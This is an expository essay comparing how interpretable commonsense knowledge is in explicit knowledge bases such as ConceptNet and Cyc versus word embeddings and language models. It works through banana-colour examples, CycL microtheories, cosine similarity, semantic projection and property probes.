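# Whether explicit commonsense knowledge bases are more interpretable than the knowledge in word embeddings and language models

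## Three places where a machine can keep common sense

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows about everyday things but rarely says, such as that bananas are yellow or that a dropped glass will probably break. Computer scientists have tried since the 1950s to give it to machines, because a program without it misreads ordinary sentences and makes mistakes in ordinary plans. Some write the knowledge down as statements in an explicit knowledge base. Others train a word embedding or a language model on large amounts of text, which leaves the knowledge in the model's numbers, with no separate entry for "bananas are yellow".

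The usual view is that a person can understand the written store better than the learned one. *A Review on Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (AlKhamissi, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls knowledge bases "inherently explainable" and describes the knowledge in language models as diffuse and hard to interpret or update. That may well be right, but "understand" covers several different activities, and the comparison may not come out the same for all of them.

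### Why common sense is hard to collect

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) describes common sense as background knowledge that people share broadly and often leave unstated. For example, a shopper writes "green bananas" on a list when they want green ones, but just "bananas" when they want yellow ones, because yellow is normal. Someone who writes common sense down for a machine therefore has to notice things that people normally have no reason to notice, and a program that learns from text may encounter the exceptions more often than the rule.

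The rule itself is a loose one. "Every banana is yellow" is false, and a single green banana refutes it. What people know is a default: take a banana to be yellow unless something else you know speaks against it. Logicians write this as a rule with an escape clause,

banana(x) : yellow(x) / yellow(x)

which reads: if x is a banana, and nothing known rules out that x is yellow, conclude that x is yellow. Someone who then learns that the banana is unripe withdraws the conclusion. In ordinary deduction that never happens, since a new premise there can add conclusions and cannot remove any.

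A commonsense question can also have many right answers. A banana can be green, yellow or brown depending on its ripeness, but not purple. A knowledge store that lists only "yellow" is incomplete, and one that lists all three colours without recording when each applies is of little use to anyone choosing fruit. The list of possible answers also depends on who writes it. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties, and found that such knowledge is often familiar to a whole community but absent from the web. For Urhobo, a language of southern Nigeria, the translator had to borrow words for blue and yellow because the language has colour words only for red, white and black. In at least 25 of the varieties, the verb for "melt" is also the verb for "dissolve", which made a question about sugar unusable.

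### One fact, stored three ways

The idea of telling a machine such things goes back to *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), which proposed a program called the Advice Taker. The program would hold sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them. A user could improve its behaviour by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. Under McCarthy's definition, which followed from this design, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows.

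An explicit knowledge base is a descendant of that proposal. It is a store of separate statements in a fixed notation, which a person or a program can read and search one by one. The commonest notation is the triple, a statement of the form subject, relation, object:

(banana, HasProperty, yellow)

The designers of a knowledge base first decide which relations it allows, and then people or programs fill it in. Specialists wrote the statements for Cyc, begun in 1984, by hand; ConceptNet grew out of sentences that volunteers typed in; later projects used programs to extract triples from text. An inference engine, the program that derives new statements from those in the base, can combine the triple above with "this object is a banana" and conclude that the object is yellow. But the notation has no place for "when ripe". Somebody can add (banana, HasProperty, green) as a second entry, but neither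 entry will show when it holds.

A word embedding holds the same fact as a position. It assigns each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used alike get similar lists. The best-known method, word2vec, came from Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google in 2013. In its main version a program begins with random numbers, works through a large body of text, and at each word adjusts that word's numbers so that they better predict the words around it. "Banana" and "yellow" keep some of the same company, and their vectors drift towards each other. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

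cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As an illustration with invented three-number vectors, let banana be (4, 3, 0), yellow (3, 4, 0) and purple (0, 3, 4). The cosine of banana and yellow is then 24/25, or 0.96, and that of banana and purple is 9/25, or 0.36. Real vectors usually have some hundreds of numbers. The 0.96 carries no label saying that yellow is the banana's colour. It records closeness and nothing else, and "lemon" may lie just as close to "banana" for a different reason.

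In a language model, the fact takes the form of a raised probability. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. During training, the network is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then slightly adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, so that the token that really came next would have scored higher. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, has 280 billion parameters, and its training text came from a collection of more than two trillion tokens. No known parameter of such a model contains the statement "bananas are yellow". But the model might assign "yellow" a probability of 0.40 after the words "A ripe banana is", compared with 0.02 after "The thing on the table is" (both figures are again invented). Such knowledge is latent, meaning that it shapes the output without being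 written anywhere as a statement that people can read.

To compare answers of different lengths, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, took the average log probability of an answer's tokens. For an answer y of n tokens after a prompt x, the score is

s(y | x) = (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, the earlier tokens of y)

For the one-token answer "yellow", this is log 0.40, about −0.92. For "purple", it is about −7.6 if the model gives purple a probability of 0.0005. The comparison with a neutral prompt matters because an answer can score well for reasons unrelated to the question. Hoffmann and colleagues hid the questions of PIQA, a two-option test of practical know-how, and used Gopher to score the answers alone. The right answer still scored higher 73.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% when the questions were included.

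Gopher scored below people on all four tests in that study. Later models have closed most of the gap, so the comparison between the stores should not be read as one of accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary text and image questions, and the top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get every repeat and every close variant of a question right, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. SimpleBench tests everyday trick questions, and Epoch AI describes it as 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable, the top model when the benchmark's makers wrote up the comparison, scored 81.9%. Some models average above 90% across the languages of *Global PIQA*, but the best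 result in Ekpeye, another Nigerian language, was 33% on questions with four options.

The remaining failures do not always mean that a model lacks a fact. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asked models whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Tang attributes the answer "walk" to models failing to apply knowledge they already have, that the car must be there too. Test scores also need careful interpretation. Gevers and Daelemans found that, across 23 models with downloadable parameters, results on standard commonsense tests consistently predicted performance on only a few of eight related tasks. Even if a model scored perfectly, a user still would not know why it answered "yellow" or how to change that answer.

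### What a person needs to do with the store

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that machine learning researchers used the word "interpretable" for several distinct ideas. Lipton argued that any claim that one system is more interpretable than another should first define the term. A practical definition starts from the tasks a user needs to do.

Suppose a grocer's automated shopping assistant tells customers that green bananas have gone off. The engineer who handles the complaint will want to look up what the assistant's knowledge store contains about the colour of bananas. She may also want to survey the whole store to see what it contains and lacks about fruit. She will want to trace the bad answer to the knowledge that produced it, which may be about mouldy bread rather than bananas. Then she has to correct the error and check that the assistant now accepts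 green bananas however the customer phrases the question, and still rejects green bread. A knowledge store is interpretable to the extent that a person can do these five things with it. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare the two kinds of store on a similar list: access, editing, consistency, reasoning and explainability.

A system that makes one job easy may not make another easy, as Lipton's distinctions help to show. A system is *simulatable* if a person can hold all of it in mind at once and work through its calculations in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each part has an intuitive meaning. A knowledge base of triples is quite decomposable, since each triple reads almost like a sentence, but one with a million triples is too large to be simulatable. For this reason, Lipton denies that rule-based systems are inherently interpretable and suggests that an unwieldy list of rules may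 be less transparent than a compact neural network. But Lipton also separates the size of a system from the length of a single calculation in it. A decision tree can have thousands of branches, yet each decision follows one short path from root to leaf. Similarly, an engineer who could never survey a million triples might trace an answer to two of them in a minute.

Word embeddings and language models rely more on what Lipton calls *post-hoc* interpretation, which draws useful information out of a system without showing how it works. Mikolov's team did this with word2vec by listing each word's nearest neighbours. A user does something similar by asking a language model a question in plain English.

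Post-hoc explanations can read well and still be wrong about the machine. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output). Suppose a language model says that bananas are yellow and, when asked why, replies that ripe bananas have yellow skins. The reply is readable and true of bananas, but it may not describe how the model produced its answer, which could have come from the frequency of the phrase "yellow banana" in its training text.

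Users also can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by how much it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in its input as the grounds for each answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misreports what drove the answer. People can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it either, because they would need to know how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Since explanations simplify, they will be wrong on some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs instead of labeling it faithful or unfaithful.

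They give the same warning about systems that people describe as inherently interpretable, and treat that description as a claim to test. Attention weights, the numbers inside some networks that govern how much each input word contributes at a given step, were thought to be inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on it. The remark that knowledge bases are "inherently explainable" should be tested too. If a product generates its answer with a language model and then displays (banana, HasProperty, yellow) beside it, the triple is readable but played no part in the answer. The same display would be faithful if an inference engine had derived the answer from that triple.

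### Explicitness as a matter of degree

*When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) proposes judging how explicit information is by how much work a given system must do to extract it. This makes explicitness a matter of degree rather than a sharp line between facts on the surface of a knowledge base and facts buried in a network. The numeral "5" and the expression "the fifth root of 3125" pick out the same number, but the second is less explicit because a reader has to calculate before grasping it. On this proposal, information is fully explicit only if the system can extract it in constant time, meaning with a fixed amount of work. Kirsh also argued that common intuitions about explicitness are confused and even inconsistent. Philosophers have disputed whether everyday usage is that muddled, but the measure is useful either way.

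A single store can hold some facts more explicitly than others. In a knowledge base, "bananas are yellow" may take one lookup, while a fact that follows only from twenty statements takes a long derivation. That derivation can be impractical even though all twenty statements are there to read.

The other is that explicitness depends on who is looking and with what tools. A person with only the raw files can read the triple at once if she knows the notation. With the embedding, she has to compute a cosine for each colour she thinks of. The language model requires roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token, or 280 billion per token for Gopher, which is impractical by hand. With a computer and a chat window, the language model becomes the easiest to use, because she can type a question in ordinary English and read "yellow" a second later, with no notation to learn. The knowledge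 base is easier again if she wants every colour that the store allows for a banana, because it returns a finite list. The language model assigns some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "purple", so she has to choose a cutoff.

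## Looking up a fact in an explicit knowledge base

The engineer with the complaint about green bananas first looks up what the assistant's store contains about the colour of bananas. A knowledge base should suit this job well, since each fact has its own entry, but how well depends on the knowledge base. The builders of ConceptNet and Cyc, two of the best-known collections of common sense, made nearly opposite choices. ConceptNet's builders kept the notation loose and the entries close to English, while Cyc's wanted every statement to be precise enough for a program to reason with.

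### A banana in ConceptNet

The core of ConceptNet came from Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab that ran from 1999 to 2016 and gathered more than a million English statements from over 15,000 volunteers. At first the volunteers typed whatever sentences they liked. Later they filled in templates, and a program turned each completed template into a triple. Relation types such as UsedFor, CapableOf, AtLocation and HasProperty still reflect this origin, because each corresponds to a kind of sentence that people find easy to finish. The developers then added material from Wiktionary, the lexical database WordNet, a word-guessing game and the public part of Cyc. By 2017 ConceptNet had about 21 million triples in many languages.

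Suppose the engineer asks for every triple whose subject is "banana". A program finds them through an index and returns a list. One entry might look like this (the weight and the contributors are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | banana (English) |
| Relation | HasProperty |
| Object | yellow (English) |
| Original sentence | Bananas are yellow |
| Weight | 2.0 |
| Sources | two volunteers of Open Mind Common Sense |

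She can read this without any training and see who contributed it. She can also reverse the search and ask for everything that has the property yellow.

An entry's weight measures the statement's support among contributors. It is typically 1 and rises with the number and reliability of the sources behind the statement. If "green" has a weight of 1.0, she can't conclude that a third of bananas are green, because fewer people may have thought to type it.

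The subject field can also be ambiguous, because ConceptNet mostly files facts under words and phrases. Facts about the fruit and facts about the colour can both end up under "orange". A plain triple still has no field for a condition such as "when ripe".

### A banana in Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc and led it until his death in 2023, came to think that notations of this simple kind could not carry common sense. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, listed statements that his team had found awkward to enter, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and "Every married person married someone". The team moved to CycL, a language that extends formal logic. In CycL the relation comes first, inside brackets:

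(isa Banana12 Banana)

(genls Banana Fruit)

The first line states that a particular object, Banana12, is a banana. The second states that all bananas are fruit. Forbus (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, compares isa to "element of" in set theory and genls to "subset of". A rule about colour needs a variable, which CycL marks with a question mark. In the style of CycL, though not copied from Cyc's files, it could read:

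(implies (isa ?X Banana) (mainColorOfObject ?X YellowColor))

To look up the colour of Banana12, the engineer writes a statement with a gap in it:

(mainColorOfObject Banana12 ?COLOUR)

The inference engine searches for a term that fills the gap and makes the statement true. It finds no stored colour for Banana12, but it finds the rule, checks that Banana12 is a banana, and returns YellowColor. So a lookup in Cyc often involves a little reasoning, and the engine can show the steps it took.

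Cyc's developers originally gave each assertion a numerical certainty factor, such as 0.99982, but later abandoned the practice. Lenat objected that nobody knew these probabilities, only that they were high, and that people began adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places so that one rule would slightly outrank another. With dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme became unmanageable. Cyc now treats most assertions as true by default, and a further assertion can state that one of them is less likely than another. This helps someone inspecting the knowledge base, who can argue about whether one rule is less likely than another but has no basis for disputing a figure like 0.99982.

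Calling an assertion "true by default" doesn't specify when the default applies. Lenat's example is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. There are exceptions, since you can see a heart during heart surgery and can't see noses in total darkness. Cyc handles this by placing each assertion in one or more contexts, called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. One context might assume that there is adequate light and that everyone is healthy and sighted. To use an assertion in another context, the system has to carry over any assumptions that the two contexts do not share.

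Statements within one microtheory must be consistent, but statements in different microtheories can contradict each other. For example, a banana is a berry to a botanist but not to a shopper, so a knowledge base could put (genls Banana Berry) in a microtheory for botany and its denial in one for shopping. Without this separation the contradiction would be serious, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. OpenCyc, the public version of Cyc, has a microtheory that is the union of all the others. Forbus calls it "strongly inconsistent" and recommends it only for finding which contexts might be useful.

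Microtheories also inherit facts from each other. FolkPsychologyMt inherits from HumanActivitiesMt, so the over 2,000 facts about everyday human actions in HumanActivitiesMt also hold in FolkPsychologyMt. A grocer's knowledge base could similarly store "yellow" in a microtheory for ripe fruit and "green" in one for unripe fruit, with both inheriting their shared facts from a more general microtheory. It would then record when each color applies, which is information ConceptNet lacks.

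The engineer can read the banana rule in a few seconds, but she must first choose the right context, or microtheory, in which to look for it. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran (2010), in *Usability of upper level ontologies*, studied ResearchCyc, a larger version of Cyc that its developer, Cycorp, licensed to researchers. They found over 20,000 microtheories in a hierarchy that ran 50 levels deep in places. Working out that hierarchy was manual and error-prone, partly because ResearchCyc listed every microtheory as a direct child of the most general one, even where several levels lay between them. Choosing the right microtheory could easily take a trained specialist several minutes.

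### When a lookup finds nothing

If a user asks a commonsense knowledge base whether bananas can be purple and the query returns nothing, the answer could still be yes, because the knowledge base contains only what somebody thought to put in. A railway timetable lists every train, so a reader can infer that an unlisted train does not run. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, and it fails for common sense. Forbus notes that a statement in the OpenCyc ontology can be true, false or unknown.

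Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, make the same distinction in a logic programming language that has a separate sign for each case. Applied to the banana, it gives:

not purple(x): the program failed to show that x is purple

-purple(x): the program showed that x is not purple

An assistant that treats a missing fact as a false one will tell a customer that purple bananas don't exist when its knowledge base simply has no entry on them. ConceptNet can record denials with relations such as NotHasProperty, but its volunteers had little reason to list every colour that bananas are not.

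When a lookup returns nothing, it is often because the knowledge base lacks the fact. The best-known evidence comes from Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who tried out Cyc in 1994 and wrote a report. Hal Finney, a software developer, summarised the report in a mailing-list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*. By Finney's account (2001), Cyc contained the fact that bread is food but not that bread isn't a drink. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and it had information about the earth's atmosphere but not the fact that the sky is blue. It recorded that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but nothing linked hunger to starvation. The session hardly got to the list of questions Pratt had prepared. He later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc's knowledge and reasoning had not been as good as advertised.

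This was one short session, and Cyc then had about half a million rules, a small fraction of what it has now. The gaps are still instructive because they are so uneven. Nobody could have predicted that Cyc would contain the relative sizes of the planets but not the fact that the sky is blue. Finney's impression was that Cyc's knowledge of a particular fact depended on whether someone had entered it.

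In the bread example, Cyc's engine could not rule out that bread is a drink because Cyc lacked one general statement, that food and drink normally exclude each other. With that statement, the engine could also have ruled out that rice, cheese and bananas are drinks. OpenCyc can express such exclusions with the relation disjointWith, and it has some broader devices. For example, it places dogs and cats in a biological classification whose sibling groups exclude each other, so nobody has to enter the fact that no dog is a cat.

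In other cases the fact is present, but under a symbol that the engineer didn't try. The colour might be recorded for the peel rather than the banana, which is more accurate, since the flesh is not yellow. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, found six possible meanings for the sentence "Grebes have small wings" (grebes are water birds). For example, the wings might be short in absolute length, short compared with those of other water birds, or small compared with the rest of the grebe's body. The team gave each meaning its own relation. In the encyclopedia article they were encoding, the sentence had the most complicated meaning, that the wings are small for the bird's body size by the standards of water birds. Someone who searches for the absolute wing length will get no answer, although the knowledge base contains what the article said.

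CycL also allows names built from other names. One can write LiquidForm(nitrogen) without creating a separate symbol for liquid nitrogen. This keeps the vocabulary small, but it also means a search for "liquid-nitrogen" returns nothing.

Some facts follow from a knowledge base although nobody has written them in it. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995. Its developers entered one assertion, that occupations are more or less separate unless one is a special case of another, and about a thousand rules such as "Surgeons are doctors". This saved them from entering about a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". An engineer who searches the raw text for an entry that mentions both surgeons and masons will find none, but the inference engine can work out that surgeons are rarely masons if she queries it.

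Cyc's inference engine may also miss conclusions that follow from its assertions. Lenat wrote that the team "gave up completeness of inference in return for expressiveness and efficiency". Cyc has more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules to speed up the search, and its developers switched off the most general one in 2010 because the system ran faster without it. A user can also limit the engine's search time and number of steps. An empty result may therefore mean only that the engine found no answer within those limits, and the engineer has to raise them and ask again before she learns anything about bananas.

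### Inspecting the whole

So far the engineer has known what she was looking for. People who call knowledge bases transparent usually have something broader in mind, that anyone can open the store and see what is in it. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on commonsense reasoning, considered how outsiders might do that for Cyc. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, is a proposal for an evaluation and not the results of one, and it relies in part on what other researchers had told Davis. It remains useful because it separates two questions that are easy to run together:

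accuracy = true statements in the store / all statements in the store

coverage = relevant facts in the store / all relevant facts

Davis presumed that Cyc's accuracy was close to 1, since people wrote its assertions by hand. A reviewer with access to Cyc could check this by reading a random sample. For example, if she read 400 assertions and found 380 true, she would estimate the accuracy at 95%, give or take about two percentage points. At ten seconds per assertion, this would take a little over an hour. Davis also suspected that different people might have used the same symbol in slightly different senses. The sample would miss this problem, because two assertions that share a symbol could each be true under a different reading of it. Finding such cases would take very careful analysis.

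Coverage can't be measured this way because nobody has a list of everything people take for granted from which to draw a sample. Davis saw no way to build a representative set of commonsense inferences and suggested trying several imperfect ones, including the inferences a reader needs to follow some short stories. Measuring a language model's coverage is difficult for the same reason as measuring Cyc's.

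Davis wrote that Cyc was, by all reports, hard for a newcomer to use and even harder to inspect internally, so any evaluation would need help from the people who built it. Outsiders could mostly see only the public part. OpenCyc 4.0, released in 2012, had 239,000 concepts and 2,039,000 facts, while ResearchCyc had 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts. The OpenCyc facts were mostly about which categories fall under which others, so someone who looked up bananas was more likely to learn that they are fruit than that they are yellow.

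Even with full access, size would defeat a reader. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the complete store at approximately 30 million assertions, which fits the "tens of millions" of rules in Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021). At ten seconds each, reading them would take

30,000,000 × 10 seconds = 300,000,000 seconds, or about 83,000 hours

Reading 30 million assertions at ten seconds each would take about 42 years, at 2,000 working hours a year. OpenCyc alone would take nearly three. A rule with several variables and an unfamiliar context would take longer than ten seconds to read. Reading every assertion once would also not reveal which ones conflict. The number of pairs to compare is n(n − 1)/2, which is about 450 trillion for 30 million assertions.

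Because a knowledge base stores its facts as separate entries, a program can go through all of them and find patterns that a human reader might miss. In the 2021 study *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues looked for prejudice in ConceptNet. They listed groups of people by origin, religion, gender and profession, and extracted the triples about each group. They then used automatic classifiers to judge whether each statement put the group in a good or a bad light, and compared the groups. They found severe biases in all four categories, some in the number of statements about a group and some in the tone of those statements.

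The classifiers were trained models and will have misjudged some statements, but anyone who doubts a count can read the triples behind it. To study the same question in a language model, a researcher has to choose prompts, and different prompts may bring out different prejudices. Counting triples in a file avoids that problem, but someone still has to think of the question, and a query about insults to lawyers won't turn up a mistake about green bananas.

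A person can only look up a fact this way if they have the file. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in early 2017 and closed ResearchCyc in about 2019. The OpenCyc material survives in NextKB, a knowledge base at Northwestern University that outsiders can download and browse. The full Cyc remains a commercial product, and Tudor and colleagues (2025) found it hard to say how extensive it is because it is proprietary. An outsider in 2026 can therefore examine an old and mostly taxonomic portion of Cyc, but cannot inspect the rest. Anyone can still download all of ConceptNet, but the project that collected sentences from volunteers has ended, and the version that researchers usually download, 5.7, dates from 2019. Interest has largely moved to collections that language models help to write.

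### What the names contribute

The engineer can read (banana, HasProperty, yellow) because she already knows English. Drew McDermott, then an AI researcher at MIT, thought this kind of readability had misled the field. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he complained that programmers used "wishful mnemonics", giving a procedure a name like UNDERSTAND and then crediting the program with understanding. He suggested calling the procedure something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood.

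The same treatment works on a knowledge base. Rename the symbols, and the banana triple becomes

(G0017, G0002, G0033)

If "banana" is renamed G0017 throughout the knowledge base, the inference engine runs exactly as before, since it only checks whether two symbols are the same. But a human reader loses everything the word brought to mind, such as the peel, the taste and the bunch on the kitchen table. She probably assumed without noticing that the system had some of this knowledge too, when it may contain only four triples about G0017.

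Someone who saw only the symbol "Person" in a list would not have guessed what questions Cyc's statements about it allowed. In a comment under *Obituary for Cyc*, a reader recalls an example from an early 1990s documentary. Cyc's assertions implied that an electric shaver in a man's hand was in some sense part of him, and also that people have no electrical parts. This led to a query about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving.

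Defenders of knowledge bases can reply that the names are not all there is. Forbus writes that the meanings of Cyc's concepts, like those of words in human language, are constrained by the statements people make with them. One can see how far this goes with a very small store:

(banana, IsA, fruit), (banana, HasProperty, yellow)

(lime, IsA, fruit), (lime, HasProperty, green)

If someone replaces all the names with codes, a reader can't tell which code was the banana, because swapping banana with lime and yellow with green gives back the same four triples. If a lemon is added as another yellow fruit, the lime can be identified as the only fruit whose colour no other fruit shares. The banana and the lemon are still interchangeable until another triple records that lemons are sour. Each new statement eliminates some of the ways of matching codes to things. Rules eliminate more of them than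 triples do, and so do restrictions on what a relation can apply to. For example, OpenCyc requires the subject of a "likes" statement to be some kind of agent.

A patient analyst could probably work out a lot in this way from a knowledge base with millions of statements, but she would still be matching one pattern of symbols to another. To know that G0033 is the colour of this particular fruit, she needs something that connects the symbol to the world. Forbus mentions one way to do this, letting statements refer to objects that a vision system has picked out. ConceptNet relies mostly on the English word itself to make the connection.

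The reply therefore answers only part of McDermott's objection. The statements in a knowledge base do constrain what its symbols can mean, and an engineer can find out how tightly by reading every statement about a symbol while ignoring its name. If she relies on the name alone, she learns what the person who chose it had in mind, which may be much more than the inference engine can use.

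## Testing what a word embedding holds

Suppose now that the grocer's assistant runs on a word embedding. The engineer can open the file as easily as she opened ConceptNet, but the entry for "banana" is a list of 300 unlabelled numbers. She can't look up the banana's colour, so she has to run a test for it and interpret the result.

### Why the numbers have no labels

*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) explains that each dimension of early word vectors was labeled with a context word and recorded how often that word appeared near the target word. Part of the vector for "banana" might read peel 310, ripe 240, yellow 95, engine 1 (these counts are invented). Anyone reading this vector can tell what was counted, though not whether "yellow" described the banana or the bowl it sat in.

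Word2vec and GloVe, a similar method from Stanford, compress this information into a few hundred dimensions and lose the labels. This is partly because training compares vectors only by multiplying them together, and the products stay the same if the whole space is rotated. Rotation changes every word's numbers but not its neighbours, so nothing in the training ties a particular dimension to a particular meaning.

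In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) examined what the dimensions contain by picking a word, finding the dimensions where it had its most extreme values, and listing the other words with extreme values there. For "mathematics" in GloVe, one dimension's list included "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational" and another's included "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses".

### Neighbours and analogies

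Since single numbers mean so little, most tests compare whole vectors, usually by their cosine. Take three new invented vectors, each of length 3:

banana = (2, 2, 1), lemon = (1, 2, 2), yellow = (2, 1, 2)

cos(banana, lemon) = (2×1 + 2×2 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

cos(banana, yellow) = (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

The cosine of lemon and yellow is also 8/9. All three pairs have the same cosine, even though a banana and a lemon are both fruit and yellow is the colour of each.

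The simplest test is to list a word's nearest neighbours, which can reveal gross problems. If the neighbours of "banana" were "republic" and "dictator", the engineer would know that the training text was about politics. But if the list contains "lemon", "peel" and "yellow", she has to work out how each word relates to "banana". *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) describes such embeddings as an unusually good default for scientific work on meaning, but lists several weaknesses. Each word has one vector for all its senses, so "orange" is as ambiguous here as in ConceptNet. A few dominant directions can distort all the similarities, although simple processing often fixes this. The neighbours can also change with the choice of algorithm.

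Analogies are an attempt to isolate one relation. If the step from a fruit to its colour were the same throughout the space, the engineer could take the step from "lime" to "green" and apply it to "banana":

green − lime + banana ≈ yellow

The famous example of the analogy test is king − man + woman ≈ queen. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) review criticism of this test in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that a program can often find the right answer by taking the word closest to one of the words in the question. In the banana example, "yellow" might come out only because it is the nearest word to "green", and the same sum could then return "yellow" for a plum. A failed analogy doesn't prove much either, because wooden things may share one pattern in their vectors and plastic things another, and the test won't detect either pattern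 unless the two are parallel.

### Projection onto a scale

A user can also choose the property in advance and draw a line for it. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, did this for size by subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large". They then projected the vector of each animal onto the resulting line:

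size of horse = (horse · size) / |size|

In an invented example with two-number vectors, small is (1, 3) and large is (5, 0). Subtracting small from large gives the size line, (4, −3), which has length 5. A horse at (4, 1) scores (16 − 3)/5 = 2.6, and a mouse at (2, 3) scores (8 − 9)/5 = −0.2, so the horse ranks as larger.

A line based on one pair of words is unreliable, so the team used three words for each end (small, little and tiny; large, big and huge) and averaged the nine lines between them. The nine lines pointed in only loosely similar directions. Grand, Blank and colleagues reported in *Semantic projection* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, that the average cosine between one line and the mean of the other eight was 0.533, which is an angle of about 58 degrees.

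Each of the 52 tests on GloVe paired a category with a property, such as animals with danger or clothing with cost. In each test, 25 people rated the same items. The median correlation between the projections and the human ratings was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best result was 0.94, for first names by gender, and the worst was −0.15, for cities by cost. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the low correlations, because the average ratings were very reliable (a median of 0.94 when the team compared one half of the raters with the other). Projecting onto the words for only one end of the scale, instead of using both ends, reduced the median correlation to 0.06.

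This is impressive for a method that trains on no human ratings, and it shows that one embedding can contain several orderings of the same animals. Researchers have used similar lines to find and reduce gender bias in embeddings. But the user has to know which scale to ask about, and the arithmetic returns a number even when the scale doesn't apply to the word, such as a position for "banana" on the line from "stupid" to "smart".

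Colour is harder to test because it isn't a single scale, and Grand and colleagues left it for future work. The engineer could draw a line from "green" to "yellow" and place fruit along it, but a purple plum would also get a position on that line.

### Probes for single properties

A probe, which is a small model trained to predict a property from a vector, does not need a scale. To build one for "yellow", a researcher collects words for things that are yellow and things that are not, and trains the probe to separate their vectors. The simplest kind multiplies each of the 300 numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the word "yellow" if the total is high enough. If the probe also correctly classifies words it was not trained on, the researcher concludes that the embedding contains information about whether things are yellow.

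Sommerauer and Fokkens applied this to word2vec. They took their properties mainly from a collection in which 30 people described each of 638 concepts. Such lists are a poor source of negative examples because people leave out the obvious; participants described a falcon as a bird, for example, but not as an animal. So the researchers added negative examples that they or crowd workers had checked. They trained each probe on all the words but one, tested it on the remaining word, and repeated this for every word. For comparison, they also averaged the vectors of the known positive words and counted the nearest neighbours of that average as positive.

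The F1 score combines precision P (the share of "yellow" verdicts that are right) with recall R (the share of yellow things that the probe finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows their results and adds a column with the F1 score of a rule that answers "yes" to every word, calculated from the number of positive and negative examples.

| Property | Always "yes" | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
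|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Red | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Black | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Made of wood | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Dangerous | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Used in cooking | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Has wheels | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens expected text to reveal properties that affect how people deal with a thing. People warn each other about dangerous things and put cooking ingredients in recipes, so the words used around these things reflect those properties. An object's colour usually matters less, and writers may not mention it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention an object's colour less often when it has one typical colour than when it comes in several.

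The scores for yellow and red fit this explanation. The linear probe for yellow scored barely higher than a rule that always answers yes, and it had only 24 yellow things to learn from. The 0.88 for danger is less impressive than it looks, because always answering yes would score 0.77. Cooking is a much clearer success. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) cites two earlier studies consistent with the colour results, in which word vectors captured categories better than they captured perceptual properties such as colour and size.

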